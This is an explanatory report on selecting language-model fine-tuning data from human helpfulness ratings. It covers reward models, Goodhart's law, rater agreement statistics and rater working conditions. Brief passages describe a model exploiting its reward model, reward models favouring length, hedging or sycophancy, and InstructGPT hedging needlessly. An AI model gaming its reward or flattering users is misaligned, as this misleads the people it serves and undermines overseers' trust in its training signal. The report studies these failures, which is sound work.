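# Choosing fine-tuning data by human judgements of helpfulness: reliability, bias and Goodhart's law

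## How judged helpfulness decides what a model is trained on

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on a small, chosen set of examples, after a much longer first stage of training on bulk text. Developers use it to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. One common way to choose the examples is to show people a model's answers, ask which are helpful, and train on those. This report calls these people "raters", though the literature also calls them annotators, labellers or contractors.

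The developer wants answers that actually help the person who asked, but gets a record of whether a rater, who is usually someone else, thought an answer would help. Judged helpfulness is therefore a proxy, a quantity the developer can measure and uses in place of the one that matters. It is often a decent proxy, but a procedure that keeps the highest-scoring answers also tends to keep answers whose scores overstate their helpfulness, and this gets worse as the procedure becomes more selective.

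### From continuing text to answering questions

In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts each successive token, which is a word or a piece of one, in an enormous amount of text. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. OpenAI's *gpt oss*, the documentation for a family of openly released models, puts the amount of text at "trillions of tokens".

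A pretrained model can reproduce many facts, but nothing in its pretraining makes it stop once it has answered a question. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) shows Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong pretrained model, continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona, an executive order, a law on internet gambling and facts about the 2009 calendar.

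Supervised fine-tuning changes this behaviour with examples. Each example pairs a prompt (the user's input) with an answer worth imitating, and the model trains to reproduce the answer. The model still predicts text as it did in pretraining, and only the text differs, so the choice of answers matters a great deal. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for outside developers, says the first step is to build a dataset that determines what "good" looks like.

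A small fine-tuning dataset can have a large effect. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its pretrained model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, known as demonstrations, and ranked answers from the company's models. The demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts and the rankings about 33,000. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the whole procedure used less than 2% of the computing and data used in pretraining. Yet raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion.

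That result is partly circular, since raters supplied both the training labels and the verdict. But a separate group of raters, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. InstructGPT also made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, so training on judged helpfulness can evidently improve more than a model's ratings.

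### Keeping some answers and dropping others

Human judgement can enter the choice of data at four points. The simplest is the decision to keep or drop text that people have written. *Weaver* (2024) describes a family of models for creative writing whose developers collected human writing according to its ratings, number of reads, upvotes and comments. Readers therefore helped indirectly to decide what the models would imitate, presumably without having training data in mind. The developers then added several kinds of synthetic and task-specific data and filtered about 1,000,000 examples down to 400,000. The share discarded, three in five, is one measure of the filter's selection pressure, meaning how strongly it favours high scores.

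Judgement can also decide which of a model's own answers become training data. The clearest example is an early OpenAI method called FeedME. Raters scored answers from 1 to 7 for overall quality and added yes-or-no labels, such as whether the answer followed the instruction. OpenAI then produced text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and model answers that had scored 7. OpenAI described this training in its "Model index for researchers", which was no longer online by April 2024, but *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces the entries. *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, published by Scale, a company that supplies human labels, describes the same recipe as demonstrations plus "highly scored model samples".

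OpenAI used the name InstructGPT both for the models in its research paper and for those it sold. In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI stated that the commercial versions used the same human feedback data but a "similar but slightly different training method". Many outside researchers still assumed for months that the two had the same training. OpenAI later outlined the commercial models' training method in the index.

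The FeedME filter uses the rater's score directly to select training data. An answer rated 7 goes into the training set, while one rated 6 is left out. If a rater misses a factual error and gives the answer a 7, the model trains on it with the same weight as a flawless answer. If a rater finds an excellent answer dull and gives it a 6, the model does not train on it at all. The score also does not record why the rater approved of an answer, so the model trains even on features that had nothing to do with that approval. The index entry does not give the share of answers that reached 7, so the selection pressure is unknown.

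### From comparisons to scores

The other two points at which raters' judgements determine the data both start from comparisons. A rater sees two or more answers to the same prompt and records which is better. This record is called a preference label, and two answers compared this way form a preference pair. Lambert, in the lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, observes that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they can write the better one, and that nearly all developers train on comparisons and use standalone ratings as a supplement. Ouyang and colleagues got more pairs from each prompt by asking raters to rank between four and nine answers at once. Ranking four answers yields 6 pairs, and ranking nine yields 36.

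Some methods train the language model on the pairs directly, making the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The alternative is to train a second model, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score. To get from pairs to scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

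$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r(A) - r(B)))}$$

Suppose answer A has a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, which means raters should choose A about 73 times in 100. If the scores were equal, they should choose A 50 times in 100, and if A's score were 3 higher than B's, about 95 times.

Training uses the formula to infer scores from the raters' choices. The reward model's scores are poor at first. For each pair, the training program computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. The program then adjusts the reward model to reduce the penalties across the whole dataset, so a surprising choice moves the scores more than an expected one.

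The formula uses only the differences between scores, so scores of 102 and 101 fit the labels as well as 2 and 1, and a score on its own does not measure any amount of helpfulness. (Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the raters' own demonstrations averaged zero.) The formula also assumes that one number per answer is enough. If raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences. That one number also combines everything that influenced the raters. Lambert lists honesty, tone, format and length, but also the rater's culture and the interface used for the comparison.

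Once trained, a reward model can be used to choose fine-tuning examples. In best-of-n selection, the language model generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. When the kept answers become training data, the procedure is called rejection sampling. With 10,000 prompts and n = 16, the reward model scores 160,000 answers and discards 150,000 of them, and no person needs to read any. This allows strong selection with no further human labelling, but it adds a layer of error, because the reward model approximates labels that themselves only approximate helpfulness. InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted which answer a rater would prefer 72.4% of the time for raters whose labels they were trained on, and 69.6% of the time for other raters.

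Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the same reward model to adjust the language model step by step so that its answers score higher, rather than to pick from a batch of finished answers. OpenAI trained text-davinci-003, the successor to text-davinci-002, this way. For the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues also used the reward model's scores to decide which version of their supervised model to keep, so even the model trained only on demonstrations depended partly on the preference labels.

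### Goodhart's law

The general worry about all four procedures is known as Goodhart's law, a name that comes from economics. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) illustrates the point with wedding rings. Sales of rings may well predict births a year or so later, but if a government restricts those sales to slow population growth, couples will marry without rings or have children without marrying. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about the auditing of British universities.

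In Goodhart's and Strathern's cases, people change their behaviour in response to the target. With training answers, keeping only the top-rated ones from a fixed set is enough for the law to apply, even if nobody changes their behaviour. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the law's mechanisms into four variants, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises.

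*Regressional* Goodhart requires only an imperfect match between the proxy and the goal. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are excellent, and raters give a score of 7 to eight of those and, by mistake, to nine of the other 90. They have judged 89 of the 100 answers correctly, but nine of the 17 answers in the training set do not belong there. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of rational agents, calls this the easiest variant to beat, because anyone who knows the error rates can correct for them. For example, a developer could ask a second rater to confirm each 7. If the second rater makes mistakes at the same rates but independently of the first, the share of excellent answers among those that pass twice rises from 47% to about 88%.

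With *extremal* Goodhart, the proxy works well over the ordinary range of answers and fails outside it. For example, raters might like answers with specific dates and figures, and in typical drafts a few of these may be a fair sign that the answer is well informed. But the highest-scoring draft out of several thousand could be crammed with specifics, many of them invented. Checking typical drafts would not reveal this problem. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows, in a simple model where the measure equals the goal plus an error, that the damage depends on how the errors are distributed. Normally distributed errors do little damage, but if very large errors are common enough compared with very good answers, higher scores among the top candidates go with worse answers.

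In the *causal* variant of Goodhart's law, a proxy correlates with quality but does not contribute to it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the example of length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to score length itself highly. Selecting on its scores then yields longer answers that are no more informative. More raters would not fix this, since the labels may already be accurate and the error is in what the reward model learned from them.

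*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a person or model that games the measure. A contractor paid for each accepted demonstration might notice that reviewers pass anything with tidy headings and a friendly last line, and write to that pattern. A language model could in principle exploit a reward model in the same way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says its experiments probably did not capture this, because the models were too weak to carry out such strategies, and it warns against extrapolating its results to more capable ones. That judgement was about the models of 2022, so it offers little reassurance about current ones.

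### Agreement is not accuracy

The second rater in the example above helped only because the two raters' mistakes were independent. How often raters agree does not show whether their mistakes are independent. Reliability is the degree to which an item gets the same label from another rater, or from the same rater later. Validity is the degree to which the label measures the quality it is supposed to measure.

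In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other two doors to reveal a goat and offers the contestant a switch. A model might answer that two doors remain, so the chances are even and switching makes no difference. It might instead answer that the first pick is right only one time in three, so switching wins two times in three. The second answer is correct, but most people who are new to the puzzle find the first more natural. If ten raters all preferred the first answer, their labels on this item would be perfectly reliable, because the raters agree, but completely invalid, because the answer they chose is wrong. An eleventh rater with the same intuition would increase confidence in the label without adding any information. This is a shared bias, an error that most raters make in the same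 direction, and averaging does not remove it.

Labels chosen almost at random can't track helpfulness, so some reliability is necessary, but it isn't sufficient. Ouyang and colleagues report that their raters agreed about 73% of the time, but they also point out that the raters had not written the prompts and might misread what the user wanted. The 73% can include cases where raters agreed because they misread a prompt in the same way.

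Labels can also accurately measure the wrong quality. During training, OpenAI's raters put helpfulness to the user first when it conflicted with other aims. For the final evaluation, OpenAI asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". OpenAI therefore knew that its training labels measured something slightly different from its goal. It accepted this because the alternative involved design decisions it was not ready to make.

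### What people still label

Human raters no longer do most of these jobs alone. Lambert divides current practice into supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether, for example, a mathematical answer is right. Programs can also help build some preference pairs. To teach a model to obey the instruction "respond in all lowercase", a developer can sample one answer with the instruction and one without it, then use a few lines of code to check which one complies. AI judges now do some of the sorting. *Invent a Dataset* (2026) includes a template for a judge that decides, without a human rater, whether to keep or drop a candidate example for a supervised fine-tuning set, and scores its relevance, prompt and answer from 0 to 10. Other judges use rubrics, which list criteria for a particular prompt.

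Human labels remain most useful when there is no right answer to check against. Lambert's example is a choice between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Judging which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder is a similar task. Developers still pay for such judgements. A typical contract costs about $500,000, and the buyer throws away much of the first batches while the two sides work out what they want. Users also contribute. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from December 2025, quotes OpenAI as saying that the data behind its o3 and o4-mini models includes information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". The report gave the company a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquires data, and it is unclear from the quotation how much of that material consists of judgements of helpfulness.

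Very few developers publish their human preference data together with the method they used to collect it. Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the best examples. For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can check whether the trained model reflects the instructions its raters received.

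## Setting the question and choosing the raters

A preference label depends on what the developer asked and on who did the rating. "Which answer is more helpful?" can mean which one contains more information, which one would better support a worried person, or which one the reader could use immediately. Raters who get no further guidance choose a meaning themselves, and may choose differently from one prompt to the next.

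### Two ways of asking for helpfulness

Anthropic left its raters to decide most of what "helpful" meant. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), raters held open-ended conversations with a model and asked it for help with anything that text could handle. At each turn the model produced two responses, and the rater picked the "more helpful and honest" one and continued from it. The researchers wanted to test a training method, not prescribe a definition, and they hoped that varied judgements would be as useful as a smaller dataset with heavier checking. They told raters that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. Raters often preferred responses with web links that did not work, even though they could have found this out by clicking on them.

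In a separate collection, Anthropic's raters tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful response. A reward model trained mainly to judge helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and one trained mainly to judge harmlessness did much worse than chance at judging helpfulness. So on many of these prompts the more helpful response was also the more harmful one, and changing the question would have reversed the label.

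OpenAI gave its InstructGPT raters far more direction than Anthropic gave its own, with written instructions, an onboarding process and a shared chat room for questions. Anthropic's raters wrote their own prompts and so knew what they meant, but most of OpenAI's prompts came from customers. OpenAI's instructions for the final evaluation define a helpful answer as one that follows the user's intention and helps solve the task. It should use clear language, answer the question the user meant to ask, avoid rambling, and not assume that "football" means American football.

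The final evaluation, unlike training, put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. But the instructions that Ouyang and colleagues reproduce told raters to rank an answer higher if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not in a "high stakes domain" such as therapy, loan applications, or medical and legal advice.

Instructions can also have unintended effects. OpenAI told raters to reward epistemic humility, or willingness to admit uncertainty. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it and listed factors such as the pumpkin's size and density. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that raters tended to reward hedging and that the reward model learned to do the same.

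Developers revise what they ask raters to look for as problems come to light. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a September article from the news site 404 Media, describes OpenAI's Project Lily, in which contractors rate ChatGPT's responses to real users. Among other things, they check that the responses are not too sycophantic, meaning too ready to tell users what they want to hear.

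Asking people in advance what they value does not settle the definition either. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,500 people, then had them talk to language models and rate the responses. Most participants agreed that responses should be factual, fluent and helpful, but the qualities they had called important correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing particular responses. The design of the task may partly explain this.

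### One medical question under three instructions

Suppose a parent asks how to treat a six-year-old's fever. Answer A is a full plan covering fluids, light clothing, how to space doses of paracetamol, and which symptoms call for a doctor. It also suggests aspirin if the paracetamol runs out, which is dangerous because aspirin in children is linked to Reye's syndrome, a rare but serious illness that affects the brain and liver. Answer B only advises the parent to offer plenty of fluids, ask a pharmacist about medicine, and call a doctor if the child gets worse. Neither answer includes any reassurance.

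| Instruction to the rater | Likely label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more informative answer | A | It covers more of what the parent might need to know |
| Choose the answer that better supports a worried parent | Tie | Both answers are equally brisk |
| Put truthfulness and harmlessness first, as in OpenAI's final evaluation | B | Medical advice is a high-stakes domain, so A's extra detail cannot make up for the advice on aspirin |

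Each label is a reasonable response to its instruction, but the labels would teach a model different things. If the form does not allow ties, a rater following the second instruction must choose for some other reason, which the label does not record. The third label also depends on the rater knowing about aspirin. A rater who doesn't would probably choose A under that instruction too, believing it to be true as well as more helpful.

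### Scores and pairwise choices

Developers also have to decide whether raters score each answer separately, say from 1 to 7, or choose between two. A filter such as FeedME, which kept answers that scored 7, needs scores, because a choice between two bad answers still produces a winner. As Kirk and colleagues point out, scores can be converted to rankings, but not the other way round. But one person's 5 may be another person's 6, and pairwise choices avoid that problem.

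The two formats often disagree about which answer is better. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both human scores and human choices for 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. The scores and choices matched in only 41% of the pairs. In 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a preference, and in about 14% the two formats favoured opposite answers. That 14% is a third of all the pairs in which both formats produced a winner.

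People seem to attend to different qualities when they compare responses than when they score them separately. In one case, people comparing two responses favoured the denser one and found the other dull. When people scored the responses separately, they marked the dense one down for its density and for not following the instructions.

Clashes like this occur even when the same people do both tasks, as Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) found in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*. They had 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course judge 720 items from Anthropic's data, split evenly between the helpfulness and harmlessness collections, in each format at different times. A person's two labels for an item matched 60% of the time. Counting "no preference" as compatible with either choice raises the figure to 88%. The remaining 12% or so were outright reversals,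 close to the rate Bansal and colleagues found.

Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that pairwise labels were of higher quality, as developers commonly assume. The items on which two annotators strongly disagreed in one format were mostly not those on which they disagreed in the other. The annotators had deliberately vague instructions to judge "quality", so a tighter definition might have made the results from the two formats more similar.

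In NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data, scores and preferences agree much better. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), annotators first scored two responses on a five-point scale for helpfulness and several other qualities, then chose between them, recorded how much better the winner was, and explained why. The difference in helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the direction and strength of the preference. The agreement is probably high partly because annotators made both judgements in one task, with the scores fresh in their minds. The researchers also averaged the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely.

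Even so, the choices added information. Among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, 45.5% showed an overall preference for one response. Some of those preferences may be due to chance, since annotators could not declare a tie and three people guessing at random will all pick the same response one time in four.

Because Wang and colleagues had both kinds of label for the same responses, they could test which kind trains a better reward model. They used RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two responses. The best model trained on scores reached 93.0 and the best trained only on choices reached 92.7, which is almost the same. Training on scores first and then on choices gave 93.7, and a further adjustment raised this to 94.1. Recording the strength of each preference also helped, as choices that recorded only the winner gave 91.5. Anthropic's raters had also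 indicated how strong their preferences were, but the researchers discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

The format can also affect a model's final evaluation. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, both from GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. They then measured how often the picked responses beat those of text-davinci-003. When people judged by pairwise choice, the reward model trained on choices raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points over picking at random, and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people judged by scoring, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on choices and 5 for the one trained on scores. A developer who trains and evaluates with the same format may therefore overestimate the improvement.

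### Who the raters are

Some of the best-documented datasets come from very few people. OpenAI found its 40 or so contractors through Scale and the freelancing site Upwork. Of the nineteen who answered a survey about their backgrounds, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, about three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. OpenAI chose its contractors partly by how often they agreed with its researchers about sensitive content and about which answers were better, with a rough cutoff of 75%. This probably made the labels more consistent, but it also means the contractors' judgements partly reproduce the researchers' taste. To save money, OpenAI had most of the comparisons labelled by only one contractor each.

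Anthropic used raters in the United States, mostly from Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace. By the time it chose its regular raters, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. It judged them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, because it conjectured that people who write well also judge well. This was easier than checking their labels, but the conjecture remains unproven. A later check found that raters agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

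Rater pools can now be far larger. OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document that Cox obtained. The judgements of a pool that size depend less on the taste of a few people, but the raters are not necessarily more varied in background.

### What a rater's background changes

PRISM is the most direct evidence in this report that raters' backgrounds affect their preference labels. Kirk and colleagues recruited people born in 75 countries through the crowdwork site Prolific. They asked each participant to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two on something that reflected their values and two on something controversial. In each conversation, up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider.

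The researchers then ranked the models by how often each one's answers outscored the others', and the order depended on whose ratings they counted. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, Llama 7B fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places in Africa. Some of these differences could arise because people in different places talk about different things. The researchers balanced the types of conversation to limit this effect. They also found that people still gave different ratings on nearly identical prompts, such as those about whether God exists.

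They also simulated what happens when one group chooses a model for everybody. In the US sample, letting only men choose tended to produce a worse result for the population than letting a representative sample choose. Letting only white participants choose appeared to raise average satisfaction across the population but left non-white participants worse off. Even the most popular model was a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others picked at random. Chance would give 25%, so participants shared some preferences.

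PRISM probably overstates how much a rater's background matters for everyday requests such as fixing a spreadsheet, because it steered people towards contested subjects. It may also understate how much the world's users vary, since all its participants spoke English and the sample skews white, Western and educated. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, cite earlier work in which annotators' beliefs and identities also influenced what they labelled as toxic.

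### What experts add and cost

Raters also differ in what they know. A paediatrician would catch the aspirin error in the fever example, but a rater who had never heard of Reye's syndrome would miss it. Raters in a general pool can skip such cases instead of getting them wrong. OpenAI generally told raters to skip evaluations they lacked the expertise for, and HelpSteer2's annotators skipped some tasks they could not rate effectively. Skipping keeps out some bad labels, but it may leave a dataset with few labels where expert judgement matters most.

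Generalists are fairly cheap. PRISM paid its participants £9 an hour, and Nieman Lab describes a rater on the platform Outlier who earned an average of $17 to $20 an hour on most projects. Suppose a generalist costs $20 an hour, a doctor costs $200, and each can judge ten pairs an hour. A budget of $10,000 then buys 5,000 labels from generalists or 500 from doctors. Doctors are the better choice where generalists share a misconception, but a poor choice for deciding which of two correct explanations is easier to follow, which a patient may judge better. A developer can also send doctors only the medical prompts.

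Anthropic hired professional writers to compose conversations in which an assistant gave high-quality, honest help, but its crowdworkers preferred the model's responses to the writers' about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues advise caution about this result and doubt that it represents performance on real-world tasks. Still, it suggests that non-expert raters will not always prefer expert work.

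### Time, pay and unclear criteria

Even a well-chosen rater may not be able to do the job properly. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the trade union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. Median pay was $15 an hour, and only 30% of respondents were paid for time when no tasks were available. More than half of those who had an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Some 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training, and the report also lists unclear evaluation metrics as a problem. The survey covers data work in general, not just preference rating, and the union has an interest in its findings.

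*The Guardian* gave a similar account of people who rate Google's AI products. One rater, quoted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, felt pressured to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes, and had panic attacks.

Other raters are more positive. The Outlier rater called the work an "incredibly helpful" source of income. All 19 OpenAI contractors who answered a satisfaction survey agreed that their instructions were clear, and about nine in ten agreed that the pay was fair, although they may have answered more favourably because OpenAI ran the survey.

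None of these accounts measured the effect on labels, so we don't know how much error poor conditions cause, but they could plausibly cause some. If two responses contain eight factual claims each, a rater with ten minutes has less than 40 seconds to check each claim, and reading the responses and writing comments reduce that further. Most people would instead judge by what they can see at a glance, such as fluency or a confident tone.

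Paying raters by the task gives them another reason to hurry. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on Upwork, where they could easily pay by the hour. But workers on Mechanical Turk produced data much faster and supplied about 80% of it. When raters pointed out that some models took longer to respond, Anthropic raised the pay for those tasks.

### Raters who use AI or choose badly on purpose

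Some raters get a chatbot to do the work. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, and two of them said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Another said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Mercor, which supplies some of these contractors, told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. Reviewers look for signs such as repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. An internal document forbids them to use AI detection tools, on the grounds that they are unreliable.

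Cox's reporting shows that this happens, but not how often. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise research abstracts, and estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33% to 46% had used a language model. The figure does not carry over directly to preference labels, because workers have much more reason to use a chatbot for writing a summary than for choosing between two answers. But chatbot use is also harder to detect in preference labels, since a reviewer has no prose to inspect.

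If many raters consult the same few chatbots, they will tend to make the same errors, which may make their labels look more reliable. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that pretrained language models agreed with one another more than human annotators did, and they suggest that this may reflect bias and a lack of diversity in the models. A developer who pays for human judgement could therefore receive a chatbot's preferences and take the high agreement as a sign of quality.

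A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about deliberately sabotaging the ratings, either by ignoring the responses and choosing at random or by picking the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too. In a pool of 500 equally active raters, one saboteur supplies 0.2% of the labels. But where 20 people supply 80% of the data, as with Anthropic's early raters, each of them supplies about 4% on average. Random choices mostly dilute the labels, whereas deliberately bad ones favour worse answers. If each pair has only one rater, nobody can outvote the saboteur.

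### Whether strain changes what raters prefer

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that the working conditions of honest raters could also bias labels by affecting "rater state", their term for a rater's emotional condition and attention during the work. They hypothesise that raters under sustained psychological strain come to prefer answers that acknowledge feelings immediately and offer unconditional validation, and that models then learn this style. Nobody has tested this hypothesis, and they say that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with limited direct evidence from preference ranking.

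They do show how a small shift could survive in a large dataset. Let p₀ be the probability that an unstrained rater prefers the more validating of two answers, f the share of labels that raters give under strain, and δ the amount by which strain raises that probability. The average preference is then

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

If p₀ is 0.5, f is 0.2 and δ is 0.15, the average rises from 0.50 to 0.53. This would be a shared bias, so more labels would not remove it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this rise widens the gap between the two answers' scores by about 0.12. RLHF could then magnify the effect. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the odds of the validating answer relative to the other by exp(0.12/λ), where λ sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. With λ at 0.1, those odds would more than triple. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured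 the real ones.

One test of the hypothesis would be whether raters' preference for validating answers grows as they spend more time with distressing material. A developer could check this by randomly assigning comparable pairs to the same raters early and late in their shifts. Unchanged choices would count against the hypothesis. An unusually warm model would not confirm it, since the developer may have wanted a warm tone.

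## Measuring whether the labels are repeatable

A preference label is useful for training only if it depends more on the answers than on who judged them or when. Developers check this by giving some items to several raters, or to the same rater twice, and counting how often the labels match. The count is hard to interpret because labels will sometimes match by chance.

### Correcting for chance

The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of items to which two raters gave the same label. It can be high by chance. Suppose two raters each choose 80 of the same 100 answers to keep for training, and they make the same decision on 74. If each had chosen 80 at random, they would have agreed on 68% of the answers on average, both keeping 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both dropping 4% (0.2 × 0.2).

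Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters get beyond chance. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here kappa is (0.74 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.19, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The raters agreed on keeping 67 answers and dropping 7. The low kappa is a practical problem because the second rater would have kept 13 of the 20 answers that the first dropped.

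The same 74% agreement would be more impressive if raters were choosing between two answers in random order. Each position should win about half the time, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.48. With more options, chance agreement falls. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI project, raters picked the best of several summaries and matched the researchers' choice only 38% of the time. If there were four summaries, chance agreement would be 25% and kappa about 0.17.

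Scores need a further refinement, because a 4 and a 5 are closer than a 1 and a 5. Quadratic weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of the gap, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. Krippendorff's alpha uses a similar idea and works with any number of raters, even if each saw only some of the items:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole dataset. If the squared gap between two ratings averages 50 for the same item and 100 for random ratings, alpha is 0.5.

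Chance-corrected measures of agreement tend to fall when most items deserve the same label. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data, weighted kappa was 0.79 for helpfulness but only 0.43 for coherence. The gap is probably partly because almost every response was coherent (the average score was 3.64 out of 4), so raters had few differences to agree on.

### Published agreement rates

Several projects have published agreement figures, but they measured different things. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), raters chose the better of two short summaries of a Reddit post. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the exact agreement figure for InstructGPT. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers judged helpfulness and safety separately, and in a comparison experiment they gave a single overall preference.

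NVIDIA's figures come from *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The second paper describes a later dataset of about 40,000 comparisons, including code and 13 languages. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) recalculated agreement for HelpSteer2 with the disputed items left in, and did the same for MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs with four raters each. The most recent figure here comes from *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), for which 468 crowdworkers assessed how well 900 responses from AI assistants supported people's agency.

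| Data | Agreement | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarisation, Stiennon and colleagues | 72% | Raters with one another, choosing between two summaries |
| OpenAI summarisation, Stiennon and colleagues | 77% (± 2) and 73% (± 4) | Raters with researchers, and researchers with one another, on one subset |
| InstructGPT, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | 72.6% (± 1.5) | Raters with one another, after screening |
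| Anthropic, Bai and colleagues | About 63% | Raters with researchers, on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons |
| *Safe RLHF* | 69.0%, 66.5% and 61.7% | Crowdworkers with one another on helpfulness, on safety, and on one overall preference |
| HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues | Weighted kappa 0.465, 0.706 and 0.791 | Helpfulness scores at first, after better guidelines and checks, and after final filtering |
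| HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues | Weighted kappa 0.389 | Preferences inferred from scores, with disputed items left in |
| MultiPref, Zhang and colleagues | Weighted kappa 0.268 | Preferences, with disputed items left in |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues | Weighted kappa 0.890 | Preferences, after filtering |
| *HumanAgencyBench* | Alpha 0.320 | Each crowdworker with the average of the others |

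Most of the agreement rates fall between 60% and 77%, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.2 to 0.5 for a two-way choice. Anthropic's 63% may be unrepresentative because it is based on only about 320 comparisons. Bai and colleagues suspected that these were a poor sample, since their reward model was also several points less accurate on them than on the full test set. In *Safe RLHF*, raters who had to combine helpfulness and safety into one verdict agreed less than those who judged each separately, which suggests that some disagreement comes from the question raters are asked.

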